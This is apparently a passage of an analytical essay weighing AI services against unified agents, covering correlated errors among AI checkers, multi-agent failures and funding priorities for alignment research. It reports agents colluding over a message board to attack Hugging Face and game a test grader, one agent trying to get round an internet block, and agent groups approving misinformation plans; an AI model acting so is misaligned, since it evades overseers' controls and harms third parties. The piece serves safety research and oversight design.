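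In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. In one benchmark it cites, a model must repeat the analysis of a published paper using the original code and data. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic also reported how much of its code Claude now writes, which is 80% according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Human review of that code has become the bottleneck. The 80% figure is little evidence about alignment, because writing code was the part of the work that Kirgis and colleagues' agents already did well.

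### When the researchers are agents

In Drexler's sequence, services come first and prepare the world for agents. The automated researchers of 2026 are services by his definition, since they have a task, a budget and a time limit. But they also plan, run experiments, learn from the results and decide what to try next. Chen and colleagues' system starts a new session for each attempt but keeps a memory file, so it can continue a line of work for two days.

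The interval that matters is therefore the one between the arrival of bounded agents and the arrival of unified ones. It is probably shorter than the interval Drexler had in mind, because systems for planning and acting already exist and an owner can quickly widen a bounded agent's role. A wider role would not necessarily produce a competent unified agent, and the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found suggest that today's models would manage a long project badly. But the remaining obstacle is competence over long periods, and companies are trying to improve that for commercial reasons.

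Using agents as researchers also means that some alignment work has to happen earlier. Bowkis and colleagues point out that delegating alignment research only works if the first generation of research agents isn't scheming, and those agents can't be relied on to establish this themselves. A company needs some assurance about them before they help with stronger systems. The limits on their work make this easier, since a monitor can read their code and a separate program can score their results on a test they can't access. Research on this kind of monitoring and scoring is worth doing even if Drexler's forecast is right, because the services he relies on would need it.

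### Lengthening the interval on purpose

People could also try to delay unified agents directly. One reader of Shah's review suggested a mild version of this, in which a successful market for bounded services would draw researchers away from building unbounded agents. This argument was more persuasive when companies built their products separately. If the same general model runs both the services and the agents, money from the services helps pay for better agents.

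AI companies themselves now discuss slowing down. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism, involving several companies in several countries, to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. Anthropic thinks that a pause by one company would merely change who leads, The Next Web reports. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). His essay, *An Alien Mind*, appeared on the same day as OpenAI's figures on automated research (Willison, 2026), so the company was reporting faster research while its chief scientist asked for restraint. Anthropic's argument explains how both can be sincere, since a company that fears losing its lead may want a slowdown only if its competitors join in.

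A general slowdown can help even though it delays services as well. In the invented example above, the defences came too late when services made the work ten times faster. If a slowdown reduced that factor to 1.5, the defences would take 48 months and the agent 50. The slowdown helps because services cannot shorten 24 months of the defensive work, but only if governments and hospitals use the extra time.

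OpenAI offers a small test of what happens when one company restricts its own work. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During and shortly after the pause, most of its computing power for experiments with Astra, its most advanced model, went into testing safety and security improvements. On 7 August it imposed further restrictions because Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease.

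These percentages imply that total use fell by only about 2%. If Astra-class models had been using 100 processors, they lost about 59 and the other models gained about 50. Since that gain was a 17.2% increase, the other models had been using roughly 290, so the total fell by nine from about 390. The restriction slowed work on the model that worried OpenAI most but barely reduced the company's training work as a whole, and experiments on the other models may still have produced methods that will later improve Astra.

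OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what companies do with the computing power that new controls free up. An agreement that restricted only the most capable agents could leave companies free to use smaller models to develop the next ones. If the agreement also directed some of the freed computing power to defences, or to the kind of research that Chen and colleagues automated, it would delay the agents while speeding up preparation for them.

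## Whether reliable parts make a safe whole, and whose research carries over

People will rely on AI services before unified agents arrive, however long that takes. Drexler's safety premise mostly concerns single services, which developers can test, freeze and replace, but customers will depend on systems that connect many of them. If safe services can form an unsafe system, work on individual services is worth less than his model suggests. Research on aligning agents may be worth more if the parts of such a system behave like agents.

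### Long chains and linked checkers

Suppose a job passes through twenty services in turn, and each gets its part right 99% of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole job succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). With a hundred services, it succeeds about 37% of the time. For the hundred-service job to succeed 99% of the time, each service would have to be right about 99.99% of the time.

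It is often easier to add checks. Say three checkers examine each result, and each misses 10% of faults. If they are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they act as one 30% of the time, so that they all catch a fault or all miss it, the share of faults that gets past them is

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0307

or about 3.1%. A fourth or fifth checker would hardly help, because the cases in which they act as one always contribute 3 percentage points.

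In the job with a hundred services, independent checkers would raise the success rate from 37% to 99.9%, provided somebody repairs every fault they catch. The linked checkers would raise it to about 97%. They are still well worth having, but an engineer who assumed they were independent would expect one failure per thousand jobs and get about thirty. Drexler's plan for AI systems to criticise and audit each other therefore depends on how often different systems fail together.

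### How often models make the same mistakes

Simple agreement is a poor measure of this. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore start from a formula that counts only the agreement beyond chance:

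similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, nine models judged other models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test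 (51% against 41%).

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models picked the same wrong answer on 60% of these questions, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of the agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are especially plausible. Even so, shared errors make one model less reliable as a check on another.

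Shared judgements can also produce a harm that no test of a single service would reveal. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, since accurate models would also agree in rejecting unsuitable applicants. But the rest could not improve their chances by applying to another firm.

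Newer studies suggest that buying from several suppliers may give little protection. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.44 between the errors of six leading commercial models that judged pairs of answers. Between companies, it was still 0.42. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9

So the six judges provide about as much independent evidence as two. The correlation between leading models and weaker, openly available ones was only 0.07, which suggests that adding a weaker checker can sometimes help more than adding another strong one. On a different set of questions, which covered safety, the leading models were hardly more accurate than the open ones, and the contrast between the two groups was less clear.

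Studies conflict on whether related models tend to make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about two percentage points on one leaderboard and seven on the other. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that a common origin in training did not predict shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared fifteen small models on rough numerical estimates and found strongly correlated errors, with no clear difference between models of the same family and models of different families. A developer who wants independent checkers would do better to measure how much their errors overlap than to choose them by company or family.

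When errors overlap this much, a vote may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

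Dividing the work differently has had better results. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) gave models several specialised sets of instructions for checking a proof, which raised balanced accuracy (the average of a checker's success rates on valid and invalid proofs) by up to 9.1%. The same model could follow all the instructions, so the gain came from different ways of checking, not different suppliers. This gives some support to Drexler's open agency, in which one model can fill several roles, although a mathematical proof is easier to check than most plans.

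### Where groups of agents fail

Services also have to pass work to each other. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,642 runs of seven popular frameworks for connecting language-model agents, on programming, mathematics and general agent tasks. Between 41% and 86.7% of the runs failed, depending on the framework. Human experts read 150 runs closely and defined fourteen kinds of failure, which a language model then used to label all the runs.

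Many of the failures were mundane, such as agents repeating steps, ignoring requirements or failing to detect that they had finished. In one run, an agent operating a phone had the required username format but didn't pass it to its supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it, and they kept failing to log in. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports one breakdown that attributes about 42% of failures to the design of the system and its instructions, 37% to poor coordination between agents, and most of the rest to inadequate checks on the finished work.

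Some of these problems have simple remedies. In one framework that imitates a software company, an agent sometimes ended discussions without the consent of the agent playing the chief executive. When the researchers gave the chief executive the final say, the success rate rose by 9.4% with the same underlying model. Cemri and colleagues warn that such fixes are often not enough. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may repeat themselves less. They also count unfinished tasks, which are not necessarily dangerous.

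Discussion between agents can create the linked errors it was meant to remove. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 failed discussions, on subjects from medicine to finance, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Most of the problems were in how agents corrected mistakes and reached agreement. Many failures began only after agents had seen each other's answers, when agents in a correct minority could give up their answer. Checkers that read each other's verdicts before giving their own are no longer independent, even if their errors were unrelated at the start.

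These studies measure competence. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether good conduct carries over from one agent to a group. Most of the team work at Anthropic. They gave twelve jobs to a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent and to groups of agents running on the same model. In ten jobs, the agents had to write a business proposal for a situation based on a case brought by a US federal agency, such as a bank that had raised its profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two, they had to write software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

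The groups met the business goals better but departed further from the standards Anthropic trains Claude to follow. On a seven-point ethics scale, the single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher. Excluding the jobs the single agent refused to do, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also rated the single agent's conduct higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.38 on a scale from zero to one.

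The transcripts suggest why. When a manager agent divided the job into smaller tasks, any limit it did not write into those tasks tended to be lost. Agents that raised ethical concerns by email got no reply, and the other agents then stopped writing to them. In one run, a reviewer agent that had written a more balanced program itself still approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation.

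Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety as an agent. On a scale from zero to one, the ethics gap between single agents and groups changed as follows:

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

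In the news task, the newer model improved single agents and groups equally, so the groups still did worse. Better alignment of the individual model apparently carried over to the group in two of the three settings, and only testing the groups could reveal which two. But the newer model differed in more than its alignment, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from safety training. With two OpenAI models, the researchers found no consistent gap.

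It is also unclear how much the arrangement of a group matters. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that the pattern of interaction decides whether a system is safe, and reports large changes in outcomes when agents kept the same ethical instructions and only their speaking order changed. Yet Shen and colleagues varied the size, hierarchy and connections of ninety groups and found that the ethics gap did not depend strongly on any of these. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) surveys such experiments and points out that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they met. The experiments show that today's partly aligned agents can form worse-behaved groups, which is enough to justify testing the groups.

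### Seven hundred agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved a group that nobody meant to create. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

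OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents separate cybersecurity tasks that each was supposed to do alone. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started a message board, and more than fifty others found it within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had taken part in the attack.

The agents divided the work. One issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the rest. METR concluded that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. It believes the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the automatic grader worked, while OpenAI's technical report describes it as an attempt to obtain solutions. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, some extremely long, and relied for much of the reading on AI agents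 that it says were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published account.

One can take the incident as evidence that agent alignment matters even in a world of services. Each agent had a single task and a limit on its computation, much like one of Drexler's services, but these limits did not keep it to its task. OpenAI's report attributes part of the behaviour to training, which had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in unintended ways. Over one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that did what its developers wanted would have reported that it was stuck.

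Someone who studies whole systems can read the same events differently. Testing one agent at a time could not have shown what 700 would do together. Tomašev and colleagues had this kind of danger in mind when they proposed watching agents trade in closed economies. The system also included people at OpenAI, who missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had begun leaving each other notes in May. In late June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but they decided the test did not need to stop. The leaders in charge of incident response did not realize how significant the messages were. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls, for the same reason that independent checkers catch more faults than linked ones.

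A later experiment supports both readings. OpenAI repeated the kind of test that had led to the attack, but gave its agents the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products. In preliminary results, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The model stayed the same, so the improvement came from the system around it. But instructions help only if the model follows them, and alignment training is meant to make it do so.

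In early May, before the agents began exchanging notes, one that needed a file from the internet tried to get round the block on its access. So the misbehaviour began in individual agents, and the group made it far more effective. Alignment researchers therefore have a reason to work on bounded agents now, and to test them in groups as well as alone.

### Six kinds of research

It is easier to judge whether research carries over by taking one area at a time, so the table lists six areas, roughly in order of how useful they are for both services and unified agents. Nobody has a unified agent to experiment on, so the entries in the last column are extrapolations from single models and groups of bounded agents.

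| Research area | Why it could help with both | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight (checking what AI systems do) | A checker can examine an action whatever kind of system proposes it | High |
| Specification (stating what a system should do and avoid) | Both have to know their limits | High, but uneven |
| Interpretability | Developers can build services and agents on the same model | Fairly high |
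| Robustness (behaving well in unfamiliar conditions) | Both meet conditions that nobody tested | Partial |
| Theory of goal-directed agents | A theorist can treat a group of services as one large agent | High on paper, low so far in practice |
| Incentive design (arranging rewards so that good conduct pays) | Rewards influence both training and dealings between systems | Low for a single agent |

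OpenAI's experience supports the high rating for oversight. In some of its products, a second model reviews any action that needs special permission. When OpenAI ran this model on records of the attack, the model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. However, the agents had not been trying to get past the reviewer, and a capable unified agent might try to.

Research on differences between models also helps with oversight, and it is one of the few kinds of research suited to services that has a tested use in training a stronger system. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, a standard stand-in for people supervising a more capable AI. Across twelve pairs of models and fifteen tasks, the larger model's accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from 75.1%. The gain tended to be greater when the two models had made different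 mistakes, although this relationship was much weaker once the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. A company could use the same measurements of how models differ to choose a model to check a service or train an agent.

The best evidence on specification is the comparison between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, where improvements to a single model nearly removed the groups' ethical disadvantage in two settings. The third setting shows that the services model adds delegation to the problem. A single agent sees the whole job, but a manager that divides a job among services has to pass on the limits with each part, and somebody has to check that it does. Research on how to pass on and check those limits is less useful for a unified agent, unless the agent also delegates.

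The case for interpretability is less direct. OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from training and discovered that serious unauthorised communication had increased. The same review would work on a service or a unified agent that reasons in writing. But it examines only what models write, so it provides little evidence about methods that examine their internal computations. Reading each agent separately would also have been a slow way to understand the attack. METR needed the messages on the board to see how the agents had combined their work.

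Robustness carries over less well because a model that can handle strange inputs on its own may still abandon a correct answer when other models disagree. Pitre and colleagues found many failures of this kind. Test results also go out of date. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends retesting an agent after any software update and notes that a new version of one model can change how a whole system behaves. Drexler sees the ability to replace services one by one as an advantage, but each replacement may also require retesting the services around it.

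Work in the theory of goal-directed agents has proved that the safety of each part alone cannot guarantee the safety of every combination. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines a system as unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a forbidden set. The proof constructs agents that work like keys and locks. Each key and each lock is safe alone, whatever the input, but a key and its matching lock are unsafe together.

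The same paper shows that a system of agents is mathematically just a bigger agent, so its results about single agents apply to systems too. However, Drexler argues that a system made of rational agents need not maximise any utility function, so theorems that assume one may not apply to it. The proof also does not establish how often real services form a dangerous pair, which an engineer would still have to find out by testing.

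Incentive design comes last because it matters most when several parties want different things. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can create coordination problems and make a team's results worse. It points out that the agents on the message board shared a goal, while agents representing different users may have competing goals and no team leader to settle disputes. A unified agent without rivals would have no such disputes, but incentive research could still help its developers avoid rewarding the wrong behaviour in training, as OpenAI did. If several unified agents arrive at about the same time, as Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis implies, the rules that keep competing services in order would also be relevant to them.

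## How a belief in the model becomes a division of effort

A funder who thinks Drexler is probably right still has to decide how to divide her budget. Besides her confidence in the services model, the split should depend on how much harm is possible in each case, what other people already fund, and how much research of one kind also helps with the other. If she gives 80% of her money to research on services because she is 80% confident in the model, she ignores these three factors. A small calculation with invented figures shows how far each of them can change the split. In it, "service work" means service reliability and governance of use together.

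### Two possible worlds

Suppose AI will develop in one of two ways. The services world has a probability of 0.8 and a 5% risk of catastrophe. The agent world has a probability of 0.2 and a 30% risk. Multiplying the two numbers gives each world's contribution to the total risk:

- Services world: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04
- Agent world: 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06

The services world is four times as likely but contributes less of the risk.

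The funder also has to judge how quickly the returns to research on a problem diminish. The calculation assumes logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of effort removes the same share of the risk. Going from one team to two then helps as much as going from fifty to a hundred. Michael Dickens makes an equivalent assumption in a review of AI safety written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, suggesting that cost-effectiveness may be inversely proportional to the amount invested.

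Let *s* be the share of the budget for service work and *a* the share for agent alignment, so that *s* + *a* = 1. The benefit, up to a constant factor, is

0.04 × log(*s*) + 0.06 × log(*a*)

A little more money for service work adds benefit at a rate of 0.04/*s*, and a little more for agent alignment adds it at a rate of 0.06/*a*. If one rate is higher, the funder gains by moving money to that work. The rates are equal at the best split, so *s* is 40% and *a* is 60%.

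On these figures, a funder who is 80% sure of the services model should therefore spend most of her money on agent alignment. She would split it equally if her credence *p* in the services world satisfied *p* × 0.05 = (1 − *p*) × 0.30, which gives *p* = 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. Service work gets more than half only above that level. A second funder might share her 80% credence but put the risk in the agent world at 10%. The agent world's contribution to the total risk would then fall to 0.02, and he would give service work 67% of his money.

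### Other people's money, and research that counts twice

Suppose companies already do service work worth half the funder's budget because their products need it, but do no agent alignment. Together, she and the companies have 1.5 times her budget to spend. The best division of that total is still 40 percent for service work and 60 percent for agent alignment, which is 0.6 and 0.9 of her budget. The companies have already provided 0.5 of the 0.6, so she spends 10 percent of her own money on service work and 90 percent on agent alignment. If the companies' contribution were worth two-thirds of her budget or more, she would spend nothing on service work.

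Transfer can push in either direction. Leave the companies out again, and suppose that a quarter of each unit of agent work also counts as service work. Moving one unit of money to agent alignment then costs the services world only three-quarters of a unit. The best split satisfies

0.06 / *a* = 0.75 × 0.04 / (1 − 0.75*a*)

where 1 − 0.75*a* is the total amount of service work, including the by-product. The solution is *a* = 0.8. Agent alignment rises from 60% to 80% of the budget, yet the services world loses nothing, because it gets 0.2 units directly and another 0.2 from agent research.

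If a quarter of service work counts as agent work instead, the condition is

0.04 / *s* = 0.75 × 0.06 / (1 − 0.75*s*)

and *s* is about 53%. Service work now gets more than half the money, although the funder's beliefs about the future have not changed. With the companies' half-budget included, and the same transfer from their work, service work would get 30% of her money instead of 10%. If a quarter transfers in both directions and companies do nothing, it gets a third.

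Research that would help whether advanced AI takes the form of services or agents therefore deserves more money. Oversight research seems to help in both cases, so it hardly matters which one a funder expects when making a grant in that area.

### What the calculation leaves out

The results also depend on assumptions that are easy to miss. The table shows the effect of changing them one at a time, starting from the 40–60 split without companies or transfer.

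| Changed assumption | Service work | Agent alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of service work removes twice as large a share of the risk | 57% | 43% |
| Benefits grow with the square root of effort, so returns diminish more slowly | 31% | 69% |
| Returns do not diminish at all | 0% | 100% |
| Services certainly come first, and agents follow with probability 0.6 | 22% | 78% |

The first row is Ngo's exception for tractability, and it gives service work most of the money in spite of the lower risk.

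The last row allows for a future with both services and agents, rather than only one of them. If the services period carries a 5% risk and a later agent period a 30% risk, the weights are 0.05 and 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18. A funder could be certain that Drexler is right about the order of arrival and still spend nearly four-fifths of her budget on agents. Shah and Ngo both expected services first and integrated systems or agents later, so people with their views need to estimate how likely dangerous agents are to come at all, rather than how likely services are to come first.

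The calculation also leaves out the option of preventing agents, although prevention is part of the argument from the services model. Suppose new rules cut the probability of the agent world from 0.2 to 0.15 and raised that of the services world to match. Total risk would fall by 0.05 × (0.30 − 0.05), or 1.25 percentage points. To achieve the same reduction, alignment researchers would have to lower the risk in the agent world from 30% to 23.75%. These figures don't show which option would cost less, but a funder can't compare the two without considering prevention.

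Timing is missing too. Money for agent alignment might do more good if spent in five years, when AI services can do some of the research, or it might come too late.

The percentages apply to a whole field, or to a fund large enough to affect one, so a single researcher doesn't need to divide her week 60 to 40. If the field splits its effort evenly and the best split gives agent alignment 60 percent, she should work on agent alignment full time, unless she is much better at something else.

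### What companies will do anyway

The jump from 60% to 90% came from assuming that companies pay for service work but not for agent alignment. Critch, who gave preference learning and robustness one point out of ten in his 2020 ranking, also expects companies to do a lot of safety work. But much of the work he expects also helps with agents. A company can't sell a product that fails whenever conditions change, so Critch thinks "myopic commercial incentives" will produce progress on robustness. Advertisers have always needed to know what people want, so he sees no danger of preference learning being neglected.

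He also forecast how neglected each field would be, on a scale where ten means most neglected. Preference learning goes from 5 in 2015 to 1 in 2020 and 0 in 2030. Interpretability goes from 8 to 6 to 2, because he expects developers to want it to speed up their own work. Accountability falls only from 8 to 7 to 5, and the theory of rational agents from 9 to 8 to 7. He therefore expects the more theoretical part of agent alignment to stay neglected, but not the part closest to products.

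Suppose the companies' half-budget went entirely to agent alignment. The best total for agents would still be 0.9, and the companies would already have supplied 0.5, so the funder would spend 40% of her money there and 60% on service work. Correcting for neglectedness can therefore raise agent alignment's share of her budget to 90% or lower it to 40%, depending on what the companies fund.

Critch also objects that progress in alignment research makes powerful systems ready for use sooner, which leaves governments less time to negotiate treaties. The calculation can't include this effect because it only allows research to reduce risk. If he is right, a funder should subtract this harm from the estimated benefit of some alignment work.

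Shah agreed with readers who objected to Critch's case for technical work on governance, and he did not accept that governance would be so much harder than robustness and preference learning. He had earlier estimated a 10% risk of existentially bad failures of intent alignment, in which AI systems do not try to do what people want, if nobody motivated by the long-term future intervened. He put the risk that low mainly because he thought existing incentives were strong. He said he and Critch might agree about those incentives and disagree only about governance, where Shah was far more optimistic that the ordinary response would be good enough.

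Even when strong incentives draw a lot of commercial effort to a problem, it can still be the largest one remaining. Shah's 10% is the risk he thought would remain despite those incentives. If a funder's 5% for the services world also already accounts for companies' work, she may count that work twice if she reduces the share of service work because companies are paying for it.

Critch's forecast about the supply of company research has held up reasonably well. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a project of the consultancy Arb Research, estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by adjusting it in response to its output. Most of them work on the training that AI companies give a model after it has learned to predict text. The estimate is rough, but it leaves little doubt that companies fund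 a lot of this work.

A lot of effort can still be inadequate, though, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Customers push companies to fix the failures they notice, so a model that behaves well only while people are watching would satisfy them.

Service work is also too broad a category for a single estimate of how much companies supply. They want their products to be reliable, but they may resist rules on how people use them. Dickens thinks AI companies' spending on policy is mostly counterproductive because it opposes safety regulation, though he gives no figures. The distinction between making products reliable and regulating their use is still important enough to include in the calculation.

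If the services weight of 0.04 is split equally between reliability and governance, and companies spend their half-budget only on reliability, then reliability should get a fifth of the combined 1.5 budgets, or 0.3. Companies have already spent 0.5 on it, so the funder gives it nothing. She gives 25% of her money to governance and 75% to agent alignment, in the ratio of their weights, 0.02 to 0.06. When reliability and governance were one category, the two together got only 10% of her money.

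Critch argues that harms caused jointly by several systems may stay neglected because a harm with one responsible party is easier to define and punish under most legal systems. When several companies' systems jointly harm outsiders, each company may have little reason to pay for a remedy. By the same logic, companies will probably test their own services and do less about how they interact with a competitor's.

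### Where people and money go

Nobody publishes figures for service work and agent alignment. The available counts use other categories and need careful interpretation.

AI safety organisations had about 600 full-time staff in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, according to a September 2025 estimate, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The compiler searched for organisations with the help of an AI tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The technical list contains 70 organisations, each filed under one heading.

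Those headings don't show the distinction that matters here. All forty people counted at Anthropic appear under interpretability, though the company's safety staff do many other things. The ten at LawZero, which is building non-agentic AI, appear under miscellaneous research. The Alignment of Complex Systems group, whose project on AI services drew on Drexler's model, has five people under "interdisciplinary". Only two groups, with eleven people between them, come under multi-agent alignment.

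The numbers are also uncertain. The count includes ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put its technical safety staff at about eighteen and thought the count missed many academics. It includes twenty-five at a Cambridge centre, where one member thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the most advanced AI. By 2026 the count was probably out of date, since safety research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete their programmes that year.

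The largest uncertainty is how many people inside companies count as safety researchers. The count lists 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, but Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment alone. Including them would nearly double the technical field, and most of them do work that companies would pay for anyway.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers papers and posts from the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts them by research agenda. According to its *Methodology* page, "Multi-agent First" was a new section that year. The section lists 62 outputs in six agendas, from game theory for groups of AI systems to ways of representing many people's values. The review lists two outputs for Bengio's Scientist AI, ten for agent foundations, 22 for AI control and more than 180 for evaluations.

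These numbers are publication counts, so they are weak evidence of effort or quality. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and one reader reported that three of the papers listed in the entry about his organisation did not exist. An agenda can also be useful for both agents and services. Control research assumes a dangerous agent, but a company can use the same monitor to check a service. The review leaves out misuse, policy and resilience, so it omits most work on governing how AI is used.

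Dickens's landscape review looks at policy more closely. It covers 34 areas and 77 organisations. Rethink Priorities, in its summary of the review, estimates that funding for putting safety ideas into practice is less than a tenth of the funding for research. Dickens cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, of three governance researchers for every governance advocate. He thinks technical safety research gets far more money than policy work, but says he has not seriously tried to measure the two.

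He did not systematically compare the 34 areas. He spent three months on the report and early on narrowed his attention to two subjects, advocacy about existential risk and making advanced AI go well for animals. He ruled out technical research at the start because it is better funded and other people know more about where its gaps are. He makes a good case that advocates are scarce, but his report can't show whether agent alignment is more neglected than service reliability, since he did not compare the two.

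The newest funding figures are in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November. It draws on public grant lists, job advertisements and private communications, and many of its numbers are best guesses. The largest expected totals for 2026 are:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Some stated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409m | $1bn | Technical safety, security, training new people |
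| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m | Biological and cyber resilience, model safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Work chosen with large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | Safety and governance in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly existential risk from AI |

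The funding listed in the bulletin totals about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders also give to each other, and they include Coefficient Giving's billion, which is for catastrophic risks in general. Even so, the money available has grown much faster than the staff, so a gap in 2025 may have closed by now. A funder who used last year's shares to judge which areas are neglected could easily put money where several others had just put theirs.

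Few of the entries have a label that matches one of the two worlds. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and three other funders together offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. A much smaller fund planned at least $200,000 in 2026 for corrigibility, the classic agent-alignment problem of making an AI system accept correction from people. Coefficient Giving's largest grant was $160 million to Resolution, and another of more than $70 million went to Redwood Research. One would have to read the grant proposals to know how much of either grant would help in a world of services.

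Other classifications are even coarser. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants using the websites of 89 organisations, and finds that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biology. Its "AI" category includes all the work this debate is about.

The word "agent" doesn't help much in classifying research either. In October 2026 NVIDIA committed computing resources worth $250 million over five years to research in Britain on the safety and security of agentic AI. Many of today's agents are also services by Drexler's definition, so research described this way could count as work on service reliability, agent alignment or both.

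### What researchers would put first

Surveys and joint statements record what people think deserves effort, which can differ from what gets funded. Eight researchers, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* by combining earlier lists of priorities. More than a hundred people from eleven countries discussed the draft on 26 April 2025, and the organisers published it on 8 May after several rounds of comments.

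It adds a third area, control after release, to risk assessment and the development of trustworthy systems. It recommends research on loss of control, along with work that would suit a services world, such as studying how several AI systems and people interact, monitoring the wider AI ecosystem and making society more resilient. But it doesn't rank these subjects or assign them shares of a budget, and because it excludes policy research, it doesn't compare them with most work on governing how AI is used.

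The paper's definitions make the two kinds of work hard to separate. It notes that researchers can't yet tell what goals, if any, today's models have, and that alignment research in practice deals with behaviour. The working definition it reports is "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". An accurate translation service meets that definition just as an obedient unified agent does. The three areas also overlap, since a filter that blocks dangerous questions can belong to different areas depending on whether it counts as part of the system.

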